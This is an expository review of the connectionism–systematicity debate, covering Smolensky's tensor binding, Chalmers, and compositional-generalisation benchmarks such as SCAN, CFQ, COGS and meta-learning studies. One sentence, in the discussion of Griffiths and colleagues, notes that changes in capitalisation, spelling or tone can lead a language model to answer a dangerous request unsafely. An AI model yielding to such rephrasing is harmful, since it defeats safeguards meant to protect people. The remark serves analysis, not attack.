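The premise that networks do not explain systematicity drew the most replies. Chalmers (1993), in *Connectionism and compositionality*, objected that the argument proves too much. Fodor and Pylyshyn reason from a network with one node per thought, and say that their conclusion still holds if each thought is a pattern over many nodes. If that were right, no network could have compositional representations, but everyone agrees that networks that implement symbol systems have them. Chalmers concluded that the mistake lies in the step from single nodes to patterns. Chater and Oaksford (1990), in *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture*, denied that connectionists reject structured representations, noting that many had tried to build them.

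The most precise of these attempts is that of Smolensky (1990), in *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures*. He describes a structure as a set of roles, each with a filler. In "John loves Mary", John fills the role of agent and Mary the role of patient. (The verb could fill a third role, but it is the same in both of the sentences below, so the example leaves it out.) Each filler and each role is a vector:

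John = (1, 0), Mary = (0, 1), agent = (1, 0), patient = (0, 1)

Simply adding the vectors for John and Mary gives (1, 1) whoever loves whom. Smolensky instead binds each filler to its role by taking their outer product, written ⊗. This multiplies every number in the filler by every number in the role and arranges the results in a grid, with a row for each number in the filler and a column for each number in the role. Adding the grids gives the representation of the sentence. With a semicolon between rows, "John loves Mary" is

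John ⊗ agent + Mary ⊗ patient = [1 0; 0 0] + [0 0; 0 1] = [1 0; 0 1]

and "Mary loves John" is

Mary ⊗ agent + John ⊗ patient = [0 0; 1 0] + [0 1; 0 0] = [0 1; 1 0]

The two sentences now have different representations, although they have the same parts. To find out who does the loving, one multiplies the grid by the agent vector. Each row gives one number, the sum of its entries times the corresponding entries of the role vector:

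[1 0; 0 1] × (1, 0) = (1×1 + 0×0, 0×1 + 1×0) = (1, 0), which is John

[0 1; 1 0] × (1, 0) = (0×1 + 1×0, 1×1 + 0×0) = (0, 1), which is Mary

Multiplying by the patient vector (0, 1) gives Mary for the first sentence and John for the second.

This works for any names, including ones that have never occurred before. If f is the agent and g the patient, multiplying the grid by the agent vector gives f times (agent · agent) plus g times (patient · agent), where the dot means multiplying two vectors entry by entry and adding the products. Here agent · agent is 1 and patient · agent is 0, so the answer is exactly f.

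The result depends on the role vectors. Suppose patient is (0.6, 0.8) instead. "John loves Mary" becomes [1 0; 0.6 0.8], and multiplying by the agent vector gives (1, 0.6), which is John plus 0.6 times Mary. Smolensky proves that one can still recover every filler exactly if the role vectors are linearly independent, meaning none of them is a weighted sum of the others. One then multiplies by a specially calculated vector, in this case (1, −0.75), which gives (1, 0) again. But at most two role vectors can be independent if each has only two numbers. "Ann introduced Bill to Claire" has three people in three roles, so recovering all three exactly would require longer role vectors.

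The designer also has to choose the roles, and a poor choice can bring back the ambiguity that the method was meant to remove. The sum of the grids for "John loves Mary" and "Bill loves Sally" is identical to the sum for "John loves Sally" and "Bill loves Mary", because in both cases John and Bill are agents and Mary and Sally are patients. Smolensky discusses the same problem with strings of letters. Defining a letter's role by its neighbours can avoid it but causes other confusions. For instance, if the letters on either side define the role, aaa and aaaa have the same representation.

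Tensor products thus show that vectors in a network can have constituent structure, with the same parts recurring in different thoughts, but not that a network will acquire such vectors by training. Smolensky doubted that the learning methods of 1990 could do this for language, and argued that even if they could, someone would still have to explain how the resulting representations worked.

### From possible to necessary

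Fodor and Brian McLaughlin replied to Smolensky in 1990. In a passage that Chalmers quotes, they grant that he could wire a network that can represent aRb if and only if it can represent bRa. But the same architecture would also let him wire one that can represent aRb if and only if it can represent zSq, or the last of the Mohicans. They wanted connectionists to explain "how systematicity could be necessary", not just to show that it is possible.

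Fodor and McLaughlin also held that a process can be sensitive to the structure of a representation only if the parts are explicitly present in it. To test this, Chalmers used five names and five verbs to make 125 active sentences, such as "John loves Michael", and their passive versions. One network learned to compress each of the 250 sentences into 13 numbers and to reconstruct it from them. A second network learned from 75 of the pairs to turn the numbers for an active sentence into those for its passive. It then transformed all 50 remaining active sentences correctly, without first extracting "John" or "loves". A network trained to turn passives into actives did equally well.

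The result counts against the claim that the parts must be explicit, but it is weak evidence of systematic learning. The first network had already trained on all 250 sentences, so the test sentences were new only to the second network. With 75 of 125 sentences chosen at random, nearly every name must have appeared in both positions, so this tests only weak systematicity in Hadley's sense. Chalmers did not offer the experiment as a model of learning, since people do not need to see more than half of the possible sentences.

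Chalmers replied that the demand for necessity is based on the wrong alternatives. A human brain with different wiring might not be systematic either, and nobody takes this to show that human systematicity is an accident. He thought the test should be whether a system would still become systematic if it had developed in other circumstances. He therefore asked connectionists for a property that guarantees systematicity in every network that has it, and an account of development on which networks reliably acquire that property. He thought they had supplied the first but not the second. His version of the demand is reasonable, and in making it he conceded that Fodor and McLaughlin had found a real gap.

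### Implementation as a defeat or a success

Connectionists can accept the argument's conclusion and still say that networks implement a symbol system. Fodor and Pylyshyn did not object to this, but they thought it would make networks largely irrelevant to psychology. They noted that people who model the molecules in rocks do not claim to have a new theory of geology.

Smolensky did not want networks that merely implement symbol systems, because he thought they would be "just as brittle" as the symbolic programs of the time. In his view, symbols describe the information in a network well, but the processing should satisfy many soft constraints in parallel instead of applying rules one by one. Chalmers argued that implementation would not be a defeat, because compositionality is only one aspect of the mind and matters less for perception, memory or the control of movement. A network could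 implement a symbol system for language and still provide a new theory of much of the rest of the mind. Eric Lormand, in *Connectionist Languages of Thought*, agrees with the critics that the 1988 argument fails, but maintains that its conclusion survives the supposed counterexamples of Smolensky and Chalmers.

A network that exactly implemented a known set of rules would be as systematic as those rules, and an auditor could assess its reliability by examining the rules instead of sampling the outputs.

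Griffiths and colleagues propose to settle the old dispute by assigning symbols and networks to different levels of explanation, a distinction they take from the neuroscientist David Marr. One can explain bird flight by the principles of aerodynamics or by how feathers and muscles work. Similarly, an explanation of thought at the computational level describes the problem a mind solves and the ideal solution, while one at the algorithmic level describes the representations and processes that approximate that solution. Griffiths and colleagues think symbol systems belong at the computational level and networks increasingly explain thought at the algorithmic level.

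Griffiths and colleagues' main reason is that networks now do many of the things that used to count as evidence that people's minds use symbols. For example, about 67 per cent of the sentences that the early language model GPT-2 generated had a syntactic structure that no sentence in its training data shared. If a network without built-in symbols can do this, the same ability in people is weaker evidence that they use symbols. Griffiths and colleagues acknowledge that these networks learned from language, computer code and other material that symbol systems generated. They also see a gap in compositionality between networks and people, though it is smaller than ever before. Changes in capitalisation, spelling or tone can lead a language model to respond unsafely to a dangerous request, behaviour they call more piecemeal than systematic.

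This proposal is weaker than Fodor and Pylyshyn's position. They held that symbols correspond to physical structures in the brain and that these structures cause behaviour, whereas the proposal uses symbols only to describe the problem that the brain solves. It does not rule out symbols inside networks. Griffiths and colleagues call for research into what networks compute internally, and for a clearer account of when one system implements another.

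*Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands* concludes that nobody has met the challenge, because a network's good behaviour does not explain why minds are always systematic. It does not defend everything in the 1988 paper, and it allows that networks might explain systematicity if their design were constrained strongly enough, as Smolensky's was. Russin and colleagues are more hopeful. They see promise in designs with a suitable inductive bias and in meta-learning, which trains a network on many related tasks. They leave open whether today's networks are truly compositional in some non-classical way or imitate compositional behaviour with useful but imperfect heuristics.

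### What "guarantee" means in this debate

Fodor and Pylyshyn wanted a theory on which any mind of a certain kind must be systematic, whatever it has learned. A person deciding whether to rely on a particular model needs only a reason, other than testing, why that model must be correct on a stated class of untested inputs. A trained network may have a property that ensures systematic behaviour even though other networks of the same design lack it. In Chalmers's terms, the user needs to know that this network has the property, but not how networks in general acquire it.

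Smolensky's algebra shows what a guarantee for a particular network could look like. Suppose researchers established that a trained network stores the agent and patient of every simple sentence as a sum of outer products, with linearly independent role vectors, and that it reads out the agent by the exact method. They would then know that it recovers the right agent even for untested names. The guarantee would cover only that step, and the network could still make errors when it used the name afterwards.

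## Testing networks on new combinations of familiar parts

Tests can show what particular networks do, although they cannot settle the 1988 argument, which concerns what networks must do. The usual method is to hold out combinations. The experimenter writes a small grammar that generates inputs with their correct outputs, then removes certain combinations from the training data, checking that each of their parts still occurs there. The network trains on the remaining data and is then tested on the missing combinations. For comparison, the experimenter also trains a network of the same kind on a random selection of the data. If that network does well, the task itself was not too hard, and a low score on the held-out combinations suggests that the new combinations caused the difficulty.

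### "Jump" and "jump twice"

*Generalization without Systematicity* (Lake and Baroni, 2017) introduced SCAN, a dataset for tests of this kind. Its 13 words form 20,910 commands, each with one correct sequence of actions. "Jump", "walk", "run" and "look" stand for single actions, "twice" and "thrice" repeat an action, and "and" and "after" join two commands. "Jump left" means turning left, then jumping, and "jump around left" means doing this four times.

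They tested recurrent networks, which read a command one word at a time and dominated machine translation before transformers. In each experiment, they compared 180 configurations and trained each one five times. The table gives the average accuracy of the best configuration.

| Commands missing from training | Accuracy on them |
|---|---|
| A random 20 per cent | 99.8% |
| All that require more than 22 actions | 20.8% |
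| All that combine "turn left" with other words | 90.3% |
| All that combine "jump" with other words | 1.2% |

In the "jump" experiment, the network trained on the command "jump" by itself and on every command that didn't contain "jump", such as "run", "run twice" and "walk opposite left and run twice". About a tenth of the training steps used "jump", so the network had plenty of practice with it. It was then tested on thousands of commands that combined "jump" with other words, such as "jump twice", and got almost all of them wrong.

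Like "jump", the command "turn left" appeared only by itself in training, but its action, LTURN, also appeared in the outputs for other commands, such as LTURN WALK for "walk left". The network therefore often produced LTURN among other actions, whereas it produced JUMP only alone. The network's internal states fit this explanation. Lake and Baroni compared the vectors for different commands by their cosine, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for unrelated ones. The cosine between "run" and "look" was 0.73, but the cosine between "jump" and its nearest neighbour, "run", was only 0.15, so the network did not represent "jump" as the same sort of word as the other verbs.

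Lake and Baroni accepted that the test might be asking too much, since nothing in the training data showed that "jump" works like "run", so they added some combined "jump" commands to the training data. Accuracy on the remaining ones rose to 38.3 per cent with 8 added commands, 77.8 per cent with 16, and 88.4 per cent with 32. The networks could therefore generalise, but gradually and from many examples, whereas a rule would apply to every case at once.

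The network did well on "turn left", but it still made errors like those of Potts's sentiment classifier. In one typical run, the network correctly carried out "jump right and turn left twice" but failed on "jump right and turn left". All 45 of its errors were in commands that joined "turn left" or "turn left thrice" to another command.

The length experiment is harder to interpret. When the experimenters told the best network how many actions to produce, its accuracy rose from 20.8 to 60.2 per cent, so part of the problem was that it stopped at the wrong point. *The EOS Decision and Length Extrapolation* (2020) points out that a command such as "walk around left thrice" requires 24 actions by itself, so the 22-action limit removed every command with this pattern from the training data. About 80 per cent of the test commands contain the pattern, so the networks had to combine "around" with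 "thrice" for the first time as well as produce longer outputs. *Jump to better conclusions* (2018) argues more broadly that SCAN does not necessarily test for strong generalisation.

Lake and Baroni also tested a network on a small English-to-French translation task. They added 1,000 copies of the sentence "I am daxy", which contains an invented adjective, to the training data. The network then correctly translated only one of eight new sentences using the word, such as "you are not daxy". It translated all eight correctly when the adjective was "tired", which appeared in 80 different constructions in the training data.

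### Measuring how new a combination is

Lake and Baroni chose by hand what to hold out from training. *Measuring Compositional Generalization* (Keysers, Schärli and colleagues, 2019) replaced this choice with a measurement. Its dataset, CFQ, contains 239,357 English questions, each with the database query that answers it. A grammar generated all the questions, so the experimenters knew which rules went into each one. They call single rules atoms and combinations of rules compounds.

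Suppose the training data contain "Who directed Inception?" and "Did Christopher Nolan produce Goldfinger?". The test questions could then be "Who produced Inception?" and "Did Christopher Nolan direct Goldfinger?", which have the same atoms but different compounds. To find such splits in a large dataset, Keysers and colleagues calculate how much the training and test data diverge:

D = 1 − Σ pₖ^α qₖ^(1−α)

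Here pₖ is the share of atom or compound k in the training data, and qₖ is its share in the test data. If the two shares are equal for every k, D is 0. For atoms, α is 0.5, which treats the training and test sets alike. For compounds, α is 0.1, so that D depends much more on whether a compound occurs in training than on how often it occurs there.

If there are only two compounds, and one makes up 90 per cent of the test data but 10 per cent of the training data, D is 1 − (0.1^0.1 × 0.9^0.9 + 0.9^0.1 × 0.1^0.9), or about 0.15. If that compound never occurs in training, D is about 0.87. An algorithm split the CFQ questions into training and test sets to make the compound divergence as high as possible, about 0.7, while keeping the atom divergence at or below 0.02.

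Keysers and colleagues trained one recurrent design and two kinds of transformer on about 96,000 questions. Average accuracy was between 97.4 and 98.5 per cent on random splits, but between 14.9 and 18.9 per cent on the splits with maximum compound divergence. Accuracy fell steadily as compound divergence rose, and the divergence explained 81 to 88 per cent of the variation in accuracy, while differences in length explained only 11 to 22 per cent. The most common error was to leave something out. For example, given "Which female Spanish film producer was M3's spouse?", where M3 stands for a name, the best network left out "female".

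Tsarkov, Tihon and colleagues (2020), in *-CFQ*, trained transformers on up to nearly 900,000 questions. More data helped, but even at a compound divergence of 0.2, the error rate was still about ten times as high as on a random split. They kept the network size and the number of training steps fixed, so the experiment does not show what larger networks could have done with the extra data.

### COGS and the effect of notation

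*COGS* (Kim and Linzen, 2020) tests networks on combinations that linguists regard as natural for English speakers. A network has to translate sentences into logical formulas. Its 24,155 training examples leave out 21 kinds of combination, and the test has 1,000 sentences for each kind.

Some gaps involve single words. For instance, "hedgehog" occurs in training only as a subject, but the test includes "The baby liked the hedgehog" and sentences where the word is the object of an embedded clause. This corresponds to what Hadley calls strong systematicity. Other gaps involve structures. Phrases such as "the cake on the plate" occur in training only as objects, but the test includes "The cake on the table burned". Training sentences also have clauses nested up to two levels deep, while test sentences have them nested three to twelve levels deep.

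On ordinary test sentences, all the networks scored between 96 and 99 per cent. On the new combinations, transformers averaged 35 per cent, and two kinds of recurrent network averaged 32 and 16 per cent. Almost all the successes were on new combinations within familiar sentence structures, and scores on new structures were at or near zero. Results also varied considerably between runs that differed only in their random starting weights and the order of the examples.

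These figures depended heavily on how the networks and the test were set up. Róbert Csordás and colleagues raised accuracy from 35 to 81 per cent in 2021 by changing how long the networks trained and how they encoded word positions. *ReCOGS* (Wu, Manning and Potts, 2023) then showed how much accuracy also depended on the notation of the formulas. In COGS, the formula for "Mia ate a cake" combines three statements: Mia is the agent of an eating event called x_1, the thing eaten in that event is x_3, and x_3 is a cake.

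The numbers are word positions, counted from zero. The formula would mean the same with 46 in place of 3 throughout, but only the original numbers are correct in COGS. The "x" and the underscore also add no meaning. When Wu and colleagues deleted both, a transformer's accuracy on sentences with a new name as object rose from 62.4 to 81.1 per cent.

The numbers caused networks more difficulty with new structures. Deeply nested sentences are long, so their formulas contain numbers that never occur in training, and a network has only random vectors for these. Wu and colleagues joined existing training examples end to end, which introduced the higher numbers without deeper nesting. Accuracy on deeper nesting then rose far above the published results.

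Transformers at first scored zero on modified subjects such as "the cake on the table". They reached 18.6 per cent after the experimenters moved some modified objects to the front of their sentences, and 82.7 per cent after the experimenters also added phrases like "a leaf painting the spaceship" to the training data, with the same label for the modifier. Some of these phrases were subjects, so besides correcting the notation, the second change gave the network examples of modified subjects, which it needed only to extend to another kind of modifier. Wu and colleagues doubt that the original test was fair, because a learner who sees modifiers only in objects could reasonably conclude that the language does not allow them elsewhere.

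Their revised benchmark, ReCOGS, uses arbitrary numbers and accepts any consistent renumbering. It is still hard, with recurrent networks averaging 13.4 per cent on modified subjects and transformers 4.5 per cent. The notation thus explains why the original scores were exactly zero, but correcting it did not make these networks systematic.

### Large language models on the same tests

All these networks were small, and most had trained only on the benchmark itself. Zhou, Schärli and colleagues (2022), in *Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models*, used large pretrained models and solved SCAN almost completely without further training. Their prompts had the model first split a command into simpler ones, so that "look around right thrice" became "look right", "look around right" and "look around right thrice". The model then translated each in turn, with its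 earlier answers included in the prompt. On the length split, a version of GPT-3 scored 99.7 per cent with this method and 16.2 per cent with the same translation examples but no splitting.

A model can therefore have the abilities a task requires and still fail unless something makes it use them in the right order. But people did part of the work by writing 8 examples of how to split a command and 14 example translations, chosen to cover the meaning of every kind of SCAN command. The few remaining errors were odd. In one case, the model had to repeat a four-part sequence three times but produced nine parts instead of twelve.

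*Compositional Semantic Parsing with Large Language Models* (Drozdov, Schärli and colleagues, 2022) extended the method to English sentences. The model first worked out the grammatical structure of a sentence, and a program used this structure to select relevant examples for the prompt. Accuracy reached 95 per cent on CFQ and 99.2 per cent on COGS. The COGS result used a simpler notation without variables. Wu and colleagues point out that in this notation, the formula for "A zebra needs to walk" means "a zebra needs a zebra to walk", where the two zebras could be different animals. The 99.2 per cent therefore does not measure one of the harder parts of the original task, which is tracking whether two mentions refer to the same individual.

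Training has produced smaller gains. In ordinary fine-tuning, a model learns to predict each token of the correct answer. *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization* (Fu and Liu, 2026) added a stage in which the model produces eight complete answers to each input and is trained to favour the correct ones. The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 8B, in per cent. GeoQuery is a set of questions about geography.

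| Test | Fine-tuning | With reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| SCAN, longer outputs | 11.88 | 18.49 |
| SCAN, "turn left" | 69.03 | 71.52 |
| COGS | 81.12 | 83.90 |
| GeoQuery, new query patterns | 50.36 | 52.48 |
| CFQ, average | 81.10 | 83.08 |

A reward that also gave credit for partly correct answers raised the first score to 23.44 per cent. Prompting had scored far higher in 2022, with examples that showed the model how to break a command down. Fu and Liu found that fine-tuned models often responded to a new combination with a familiar one from training, and that reinforcement learning weakened this tendency.

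*CompoST* (Schmidt, Schubert and Cimiano, 2025) tests models on questions whose parts they have already seen. One question asks for the person who is married to Marian Shields Robinson's child and is also a parent of Malia Obama. Two simpler questions, about the spouse of Robinson's child and about Malia Obama's parent, contain everything needed to write its database query. The models' F1 score, which measures success on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.45 to 0.26 and then to 0.09 as the test questions became larger relative to the examples. Even when the input contained all the necessary parts, the score did not exceed 0.57 on the easiest dataset.

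Fu and Liu used models from 2024 with 7 and 8 billion parameters, and Llama 3.1 8B is about a fiftieth the size of Llama 3.1 405B. These scores therefore do not show the limits of the best current systems.

### Hidden exposure in pretraining

A combination that an experimenter holds out of the fine-tuning data or the prompt may still have appeared in the trillions of tokens used to pretrain the model, and for most models outsiders cannot check. In *Investigating More Explainable and Partition-Free Compositionality Estimation for LLMs*, Xu, Wang and Wang (2026) therefore show a model all the data, rather than holding some out, and ask it to write a program that reproduces them.

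Each input in their task is a string of four letters, with two possible letters in each place, so there are 16 strings. The output is a grid of 16 cells, and each letter determines four of them. A program that treats the letters separately needs eight mappings, each with one letter and four cells, for a total of 8 × 5 = 40 entries. A program that lists every string with its grid needs four letters and 16 cells for each, for a total of 16 × 20 = 320 entries. Xu and colleagues add 20 entries for each wrong output and convert the total to a scale on which 40 entries score 100 and 320 score 0.

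| Cells that each letter determines | o3-mini | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| A row | 95.69 | 92.92 | 84.67 |
| A square block | 57.07 | 42.96 | 47.57 |
| A column | 27.31 | 30.39 | 14.71 |
| Four random cells | 0.67 | 10.00 | 3.52 |

The rule is equally simple in all four versions, but the models found it reliably only when each letter controlled a row. In the random-cell version, o3-mini's programs made almost no errors but averaged 318 entries, so they were practically lists. A test that checked only outputs would have scored them as nearly perfect. The programs resemble the speaker in Evans's example who knows only separate facts. Still, a list reproduces the data, so a low score may partly show that listing was the easiest way to follow the prompt. The models also date from 2024 and early 2025.

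Another way to avoid hidden exposure is to train small networks from scratch. An and Du (2026) did this in *Representational Homomorphism Predicts and Improves Compositional Generalization In Transformer Language Model*, using commands like those in SCAN. They measured how accurately a simple learned function could predict the internal state for "jump twice" from the states for "jump" and "twice". This is an approximate version of the formal definition of compositionality. In experiments with meaningless words inserted into the commands, the measure explained 73 per cent of the variation in accuracy on new commands, and training the networks to reduce the prediction error improved accuracy. However, the measure uses the average of the vectors at the two words as the state for the whole phrase, and a transformer may store the combined meaning elsewhere.

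### Composition equivalence

Even when researchers control all the training data, a network may not need to do anything new to handle a new combination of operations, because that combination can be equivalent to one it was trained on. *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers* (Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues, 2026) calls two sequences of operations "composition equivalent" if they give the same output for every input in a specified set.

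The table shows three operations on strings of letters, applied in two different orders, with the result after each step. Filter keeps only the vowels, mode returns the most frequent letter, and sort puts the letters in alphabetical order.

| Input | Filter, mode, sort | Mode, sort, filter |
|---|---|---|
| banana | aaa → a → a | a → a → a |
| pepper | ee → e → e | p → p → nothing |

The two sequences give the same answer whenever the most frequent letter is a vowel. Suppose a network is trained on the first sequence and tested on the second. If it has learned a single function that returns the most frequent vowel, it will answer "a" for "banana" and appear to have combined three operations in a new order.

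Pruthi and colleagues studied how much this matters in small transformers. They trained direct models to give only the final result and step-by-step models to give the result after each operation. They used 80 per cent of the possible sequences of a given length, from two to six operations, for training and the remaining 20 per cent for testing.

In one dataset, each of the six operations replaced letters according to a random one-to-one table. Applying two such tables in a row almost always gives a function that no other sequence gives, so the models had no equivalent sequences to exploit. The direct models scored zero at every length, while the step-by-step models were nearly perfect.

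The experimenters then added an operation that leaves its input unchanged. This made many sequences equivalent, because applying the operation before the first table has the same effect as applying it after that table. The direct models' accuracy rose from zero to nearly perfect, although the tables were no easier to combine than before.

The other dataset used six operations on strings, including filter, mode and sort. Pruthi and colleagues grouped the sequences into equivalence classes and varied how many test sequences shared a class with a training sequence. Direct models scored about 4 per cent when none did and about 70 per cent when all did. These figures depend on a strict criterion, which counted two sequences as equivalent if they agreed on at least 1 per cent of inputs. When equivalence required agreement on 95 per cent of inputs, direct models scored 84 per cent even with no shared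 classes, because many weaker equivalences remained between training and test. The strict criterion probably also removes sequences that are merely similar, which makes the test harder. The result with random tables is clearer evidence because it does not have this problem.

Pruthi and colleagues also found the effect in a larger pretrained model, Llama 3 8B, which they fine-tuned to predict the output of programs from LiveCodeBench. Some of the programming tasks in LiveCodeBench have several programs that compute the same function. Accuracy rose substantially when the fine-tuning data included other programs for the functions in the test, even when random strings replaced the functions' names. It rose only a little for functions that were absent from the fine-tuning data. Real programs differ in many ways at once, and the researchers do not claim that equivalence is the only cause. They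 propose that testers call a combination unseen only if it computes a function that no training combination computes.

### Module coverage

The other factor that Pruthi and colleagues identify is module coverage, the extent to which training shows each operation in the positions and next to the neighbours it will have in the test. If sort never comes first in training but often does in the test, its coverage is poor. For each position, they calculate

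Σ q ln(q/p)

where p is an operation's share of that position in training and q its share in the test, and then average over the positions. The result is 0 if the shares match. If sort comes first in 90 per cent of training sequences and shift in the rest, and the test reverses these shares, the first position contributes 0.8 × ln 9, or about 1.76. A similar calculation compares pairs of neighbouring operations.

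As coverage became worse, accuracy fell steadily for both direct and step-by-step models. Writing out intermediate results therefore made up for a lack of equivalences but not for poor coverage. Step-by-step models did well on sequences about as long as those in training but were much less reliable on other lengths, partly because changing the length changes which operations occur in which positions. Poor coverage reduced accuracy more on the string operations, which had equivalences, than on the random tables. Pruthi and colleagues attribute this to shortcuts that the equivalences encourage.

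Poor coverage also accounts for much of the older evidence. In training, SCAN shows "jump" only on its own, and COGS never shows a modified noun as a subject. These tests could be called unfair because of the gaps, but without them they would not test strong systematicity. A low score is more worrying for anyone who relies on the system when the training data had good coverage. For most large models, only the developers could find out whether it did.

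## Training on many small grammars and the dispute over its results

In the SCAN experiments, networks practised "jump" by itself and then failed to combine it with other words. Their training had never required them to use a newly learned word in a combination. Lake and Baroni, who designed SCAN, later changed the training but not the network. In *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network* (2023), they trained one transformer on 100,000 small artificial grammars so that it could infer a new grammar from a few examples. They called this method meta-learning for compositionality (MLC). Chalmers had asked for an account of how networks could reliably become systematic as they develop. MLC can be read as an attempt to give one, although Lake and Baroni do not think children learn by this exact procedure.

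### One episode worked by hand

MLC divides training into episodes. For each episode, a program generates a grammar in which four invented words stand for coloured circles and three function words repeat or rearrange the circles of the words around them. The program then writes 14 study examples, each a string of words with its circles, and ten more strings as queries. The network is not given the grammar. It receives each query together with all 14 study examples as one input and has to produce the circles for the query.

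The next episode has a different grammar. "Dax" may mean red in one episode and "repeat twice" in another, so it helps the network to store a way of working out meanings from the study examples rather than the meaning of "dax" itself. After training, the weights no longer change, so all the network's information about a new grammar has to come from its input. Large language models do something similar, called in-context learning, when a user puts examples in the prompt.

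The grammar that Lake and Baroni used to compare the network with people has the function words "fep", "blicket" and "kiki". Suppose that "dax" is red, "wif" green, "lug" blue and "zup" yellow. Examples like these are enough to work out the rules:

| Words | Circles |
|---|---|
| zup | yellow |
| dax fep | red red red |
| wif blicket dax | green red green |
| dax kiki lug | blue red |
| wif blicket dax kiki lug | blue green red green |

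"Fep" repeats the circle before it three times. "Blicket" puts the circle for the word before it on both sides of the circle for the word after it. "Kiki" swaps what comes before it with what comes after it. The last example shows that "kiki" applies last, because applying it first would give green blue red green.

"Zup" is the equivalent of "jump" because it occurs only by itself in the study examples. In the query "dax blicket zup kiki zup fep", "kiki" separates "dax blicket zup" (red yellow red) from "zup fep" (yellow yellow yellow). Swapping the two outputs gives the answer, yellow yellow yellow red yellow red.

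### The comparison with people

Lake and Baroni gave this task to 25 people online. The participants learned the function words one at a time, and the study examples stayed on the screen, so they did not have to rely on memory. The table compares their answers with answers sampled from the network, in per cent.

| | People | Network |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 80.7 | 82.4 |
| Correct when the answer was longer than any in the study examples | 72.5 | 77.8 |
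| Share of errors that gave one circle per word | 24.4 | 56.3 |
| Share of errors with "kiki" that kept the original order | 23.3 | 13.8 |

When the network gave only its most probable answers, the best of ten training runs got every query right. An ordinary transformer trained on only the 14 study examples got none right in any of ten runs.

The network's overall accuracy was similar to people's partly because of how it was trained. Lake and Baroni replaced the correct answer with a typical human error in a fifth of the training queries, a proportion they chose to match people's accuracy. The result shows that one network can learn both to follow rules and to make human-like errors, but not that learning the rules produces the errors by itself. A symbolic model with the same errors built in predicted people's answers about equally well.

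The network had a clearer advantage in a second experiment, in which 29 other people guessed the meanings of seven strings without seeing any examples. Most gave each word its own colour and put the colours in the same order as the words. After training on some participants' guesses, the network predicted the others' guesses much better than the symbolic model did.

Lake and Baroni also adapted MLC to SCAN and COGS by randomly swapping the meanings of words from episode to episode. On SCAN's "jump" test, the error rate was 0.22 per cent with MLC and 99.27 per cent for the same kind of transformer without it. On the COGS tests with new uses of words, the rates were 0.87 and 6.08 per cent. But the network trained with MLC got every item wrong on SCAN's longer outputs and on the three kinds of new sentence structure in COGS.

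Lake and Baroni concluded from these results that they had "successfully address[ed] Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge". They had shown that a standard network can behave about as systematically as people on a particular task. This answers anyone who thought it impossible, but it does not provide the guarantee at issue in the 1988 argument.

### How new the test grammars were

Besides the grammar for the human experiment, Lake and Baroni used 200 validation grammars to check the network during training. None was identical to a training grammar. In *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy*, Woydt, Wüst and colleagues (2025) compared the validation and training grammars while ignoring which words and colours each one used. In 179 of the 200 validation grammars, the same three function rules had already occurred together in a training grammar. A network could therefore do well on most validation episodes by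 recognising a familiar set of rules and working out which word stands for which colour or rule.

This limits what the validation score means, but it does not affect the comparison with people. Lake and Baroni had excluded the grammar used in that comparison from training, including every version with the words and colours reassigned, although the network had been trained on individual rules of the same kinds.

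Woydt and colleagues also sampled ten answers to every validation query. In the worst episode, only 41 per cent were correct. One function word in that episode meant "twice" and another meant "thrice", and the network often repeated things three times instead of twice. The word for "twice" appeared only once in the study examples, in a string that also contained the word for "thrice", which makes the confusion easier to understand. Still, a learner that had worked out "thrice" from the other examples could have used this string to work out "twice".

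Later tests of five networks on the same episode gave similar scores of 37 to 42 per cent. Lake and Baroni had trained one of the five on correct answers alone, which suggests that the score in the earlier test did not depend on imitating human-like errors, although that network had trained partly on them.

### New queries in the same grammar

In *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, Michael Goodale and Salvador Mascarenhas tested the network trained without human-like errors, which Lake and Baroni had reported as perfectly systematic. They kept the grammar and study examples from the human experiment and changed only the query. They generated 100 random queries and tried each with every assignment of words and colours. The network always answered 51 of the queries correctly and 25 incorrectly. For the other 24, its success depended on the assignment.

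The network answered the query worked out above, "dax blicket zup kiki zup fep", correctly for 46 per cent of the assignments. Goodale and Mascarenhas contrast this with "zup blicket zup kiki zup fep", a query from the original experiment that the network handled well. The contrast is weaker than it looks, because the answer to the second query is six circles of the same colour, so a network that put them in the wrong order would still get it right.

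The effect of colour is harder to excuse. The table shows the network's percentage accuracy on the first query, by the colour of the word that occurred only by itself. Goodale and Mascarenhas also tried shuffling the study examples, because Lake had suggested to them that the failure might depend on the order.

| Colour | Original order | Shuffled order |
|---|---|---|
| Green | 62 | 73 |
| Blue | 56 | 60 |
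| Red | 54 | 76 |
| Purple | 50 | 69 |
| Pink | 38 | 67 |
| Yellow | 16 | 41 |

Shuffling raised the average to 64 per cent, so Lake was partly right. But the rules don't depend on the order of the examples or the choice of yellow over green. Some of the wrong answers would be correct if "blicket" applied to everything after it. Counting those as correct as well raises the averages to 70 and 86 per cent.

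Goodale and Mascarenhas then changed what "fep" means. The function rules in training had always produced between two and eight circles. The network could learn a new word for repeating a circle any number of times within that range, though less reliably towards the upper end. It could not learn a word for repeating a circle nine times, or just once. Repeating a circle once leaves it unchanged, so limited memory cannot explain that failure. With these rules, the network even failed on queries whose answers it could have copied from the study examples.

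They also retrained the network with different mixtures of rules. When they left out rules that produce four circles, the new network could not reliably learn to repeat a circle four times, although its training included three and five repetitions. When all lengths from two to eight were equally common in training, the network struggled to generalise at all. The more even mixture made generalisation worse, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the network learns repetition as a general operation.

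### Three levels of evidence

Willkomm, Woydt and colleagues (2026), in *Recombination without composition leads to systematic limits of meta-learned neural networks*, distinguish three levels of evidence that a network has learned to use rules:

- Benchmark evidence is accuracy on a fixed test set that comes from the same process as the training data.
- Behavioural evidence comes from changing one structural feature at a time, such as the length of the query or the position of a function word, and checking whether the network still applies the rules in the study examples.
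- Grammar-level evidence requires researchers to recover an explicit grammar from the network's internal states and show that it accounts for the network's answers.

Benchmark and behavioural tests can show that a network fails to apply rules systematically, but passing them cannot show that it has the rules, so grammar-level evidence would be the strongest. Willkomm and colleagues ran only benchmark and behavioural tests, on a new transformer trained by Lake and Baroni's procedure and on the three networks that Lake and Baroni had released. All four networks had similar weaknesses. Five of the six researchers also worked on the 2025 paper, so the two studies are not independent.

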